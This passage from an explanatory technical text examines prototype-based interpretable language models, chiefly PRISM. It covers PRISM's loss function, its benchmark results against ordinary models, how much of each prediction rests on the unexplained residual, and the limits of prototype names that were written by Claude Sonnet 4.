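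ProtoLens scored 90.3% on IMDB, which Wei and Zhu compare with 87.1% for the weaker version of ProtoryNet, whose encoder doesn't adapt. The stronger version scored 91.4% on IMDB, tied with ProtoLens on restaurant reviews, and was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points behind it on three other datasets. Wei and Zhu say ProtoLens gives more intuitive explanations, but the main text of their 2024 paper supports this with worked examples and no test with people.

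### PRISM, a language model with prototypes

All these networks choose among a few labels, whereas a language model chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRISM, which gives a language model prototypes mainly so that people can trace its predictions to training data.

ProtoPNet gives every prototype its own weight for every species. Doing the same for every token in a language model would add too many weights, more than 800 million with 16,384 prototypes. PRISM instead places the prototypes in the space of the model's hidden states. A hidden state $\mathbf z_t$ is a list of numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies it by a matrix $\mathbf W$ to get a logit for every token, and uses these logits to predict the token after position $t$.

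PRISM computes the cosine similarity between $\mathbf z_t$ and every prototype $\mathbf p_i$, replaces negative values with zero, and keeps only the $k$ highest. These are the activations $a_{t,i}$. The active prototypes together approximate the hidden state, and whatever they miss is the residual $\mathbf r_t$:

$$\mathbf r_t=\mathbf z_t-\sum_i a_{t,i}\,\mathbf p_i,\qquad
\boldsymbol\ell_t=\mathbf W\mathbf z_t=\mathbf W\mathbf r_t+\sum_i a_{t,i}\,(\mathbf W\mathbf p_i).$$

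Each prototype has a fixed list of token scores, $\mathbf W\mathbf p_i$, and its activation sets the weight of that list. A prototype can make some tokens less likely because its scores can be negative, even though its activation can't.

In one example, a small model trained on children's stories predicts the word after "with a little" in a sentence about fixing something. One active prototype favors "bit", another favors "help", and a third favors "love" and "patience". Sixteen prototypes are active, and the display groups twelve of them with the residual.

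The formula splits the logits exactly, but it would do so for any set of vectors, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. The logits are still $\mathbf W\mathbf z_t$, as in an ordinary model. The split is informative only if the prototypes mean something and the residual matters little, and both depend on training. PRISM's loss is

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\frac1n\sum_t\|\mathbf r_t\|_2^2-\lambda_1\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_t a_{t,i}-\lambda_2\,\frac1n\sum_{t}\max_i a_{t,i},$$

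for $n$ positions in a training batch and $K$ prototypes. The first term is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions, and the second keeps the residual small. The third pulls each prototype toward its nearest hidden state, and the fourth pulls each hidden state toward its nearest prototype. In the model trained on children's stories, the last two terms raised the prototypes' average similarity to their nearest real hidden state from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251.

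PRISM omits projection. Ley and colleagues argue that each position in a training text shows only one next token, although several could have followed. A prototype should represent the whole range of possible next tokens, so they treat it as the center of a group of similar contexts. Even without projection, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest real hidden state was between 0.94 and 1.00 in their larger models, so projection would usually have moved the prototypes very little.

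They compared PRISM with ordinary models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, and lower perplexity means better next-token predictions:

| Parameters and training text | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| 350 million, FineWeb | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
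| 760 million, FineWeb | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

The parameter counts leave out the prototypes, which bring the smallest model to about 130 million parameters. PRISM's accuracy differs from the ordinary model's by at most 2.35 percentage points. But random guessing would score about 36% on these tests, so that gap is about a sixth of the ordinary model's improvement over guessing. On the Nemotron text, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 10 billion.

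The explanations are also long. The three smaller models use up to 256 active prototypes per token. The largest models use up to 32, so explaining a 20-token sentence could take 640 matches.

### How much the unnamed residual carries

The residual has no name, no list of similar contexts and no picture, so the part of a prediction that depends on it is unexplained. Ley and colleagues measured its importance in the small models trained on children's stories. In the standard version, the prototypes supplied 94% of the positive support for the correct token. Removing them raised the prediction loss by 8.08, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64.

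The prototypes account for most of the model's performance there. Even so, an increase of 0.64 is substantial, since it means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls from about 29% to 15%.

For the larger models, Ley and colleagues report how closely the prototypes approximate the hidden state, with errors between 0.06 and 0.09, but not how predictions change without the residual. Even a small error can change a prediction. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0.1) and the prototypes reproduce (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of only 0.01. If one token has weights of (5, 0) and another has (4, 20), the prototypes alone give them logits of 5 and 4. With the residual, the logits are 5 and 6, so the second token ranks higher. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues divided an image classifier into prototypes, most of the information that separated the classes was in the remainder.

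Adding prototypes to an already trained language model worked less well than training with them from the start. Prototypes added afterward supplied 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, and their average similarity to the nearest hidden state was at most 0.47.

### Names written by another language model

Ley and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 name the 16,384 prototypes, because naming them by hand would have taken too long. For each prototype, the model received the tokens the prototype favors most and summaries of the contexts that activate it, then wrote a short name and description. They call the results "lightweight, human-readable summaries" of surface behavior and use them for browsing the prototypes. They report no test of whether the names are accurate.

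The paper's own examples suggest that many names are roughly right but miss what the prototype responds to:

| Name | Favored tokens | What the name misses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological concepts | purpose, belonging, ownership, identity, achievement | The contexts shown end in "a sense of" |
| Year numbers | 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939, 1940 | All are from the Second World War |
| Place-name completion | Francisco, Diego, Antonio, Jose, Bernardino | All follow "San" |
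| Physics and Chemistry | physics, chemistry, economics | Economics |

The first prototype might represent a topic, a phrase or both. Sentences about psychology that don't contain the phrase could test this, as could phrases such as "a sense of direction" in texts about hiking. The first three examples come from a gallery for which Ley and colleagues favored prototypes whose tokens and contexts visibly agree, so names for typical prototypes may be worse.

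Experiments that strengthen or weaken prototypes give only indirect support for the prototypes' names. When Ley and colleagues strengthened a prototype named "Cancer", the model wrote about smoking and cancer. This was almost inevitable, since the prototype directly raises the logits of "cancer" and "disease". The result confirms which tokens the prototype makes more likely, but it doesn't show which contexts activate it.

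In a larger test, Ley and colleagues weakened 86 prototypes that a keyword list had linked to sexual content. Another language model rated such content from 0 to 2 in 50,000 pairs of texts, each with one text generated with the intervention and one without. The intervention lowered the average from 0.67 to 0.15 with almost no loss of writing quality. This result is useful, but it doesn't validate the prototypes' names, because the prototypes were selected by their favored tokens. They acknowledge that some of the 86 concerned gender in general. The intervention was also imprecise, since 2,060 of the 17,170 texts that scored 0 without it had counterparts that scored higher with it.

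### Mixed, duplicate and unreadable prototypes

Text networks have the same kinds of bad prototypes as image networks, though there is less evidence for this. None of these studies measured purity or consistency, which depend on annotations like the body parts marked in CUB's images. A comparable test would need sentences that people had labeled separately for topic, tone and grammar.

PRISM provides the clearest examples of prototypes that mix meanings. In one small model, the prototype that contributed most for a sentence about a dragon favored "story", "bird", "and", "new", "cat" and "dog". That model's prototypes lay very close to real hidden states, but this did not ensure that each had a single meaning, just as projection does not ensure it in image models. When only 8 prototypes could be active instead of 16, one that favored "dragon", "knight" and "king" appeared.

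Unrelated positions also often share a prototype, which is another sign of mixing. In the standard small model, 73% of randomly chosen pairs of positions shared at least one active prototype. If the model used all 1,024 prototypes equally often and independently, the figure would be about 22%. Some prototypes must therefore be active in many contexts. They may represent something common, such as ordinary grammar, or a mixture that nobody could name.

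Duplicates seem to be less of a problem in small text classifiers than in ProtoPNet. Wen (2025), in *Language Model Meets Prototypes*, reports that 90% to 95% of the prototypes in one such classifier were distinct when it had 10 to 40 of them. ProtoryNet's surplus prototypes were mostly unused rather than repeated, which made them easy to remove. Its short list still includes some prototypes with similar meanings, such as two about waiting a long time for an order.

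Unreadable prototypes are rare where a network displays real sentences, although "but eh" is nearly unreadable. PRISM's prototypes can be harder to interpret because a user sees lists of tokens and fragments of context. One of them favors "Please", a left-pointing arrow and "Always". Claude gave it the precise-sounding name "Normative Instructional Prose", which doesn't explain the arrow.
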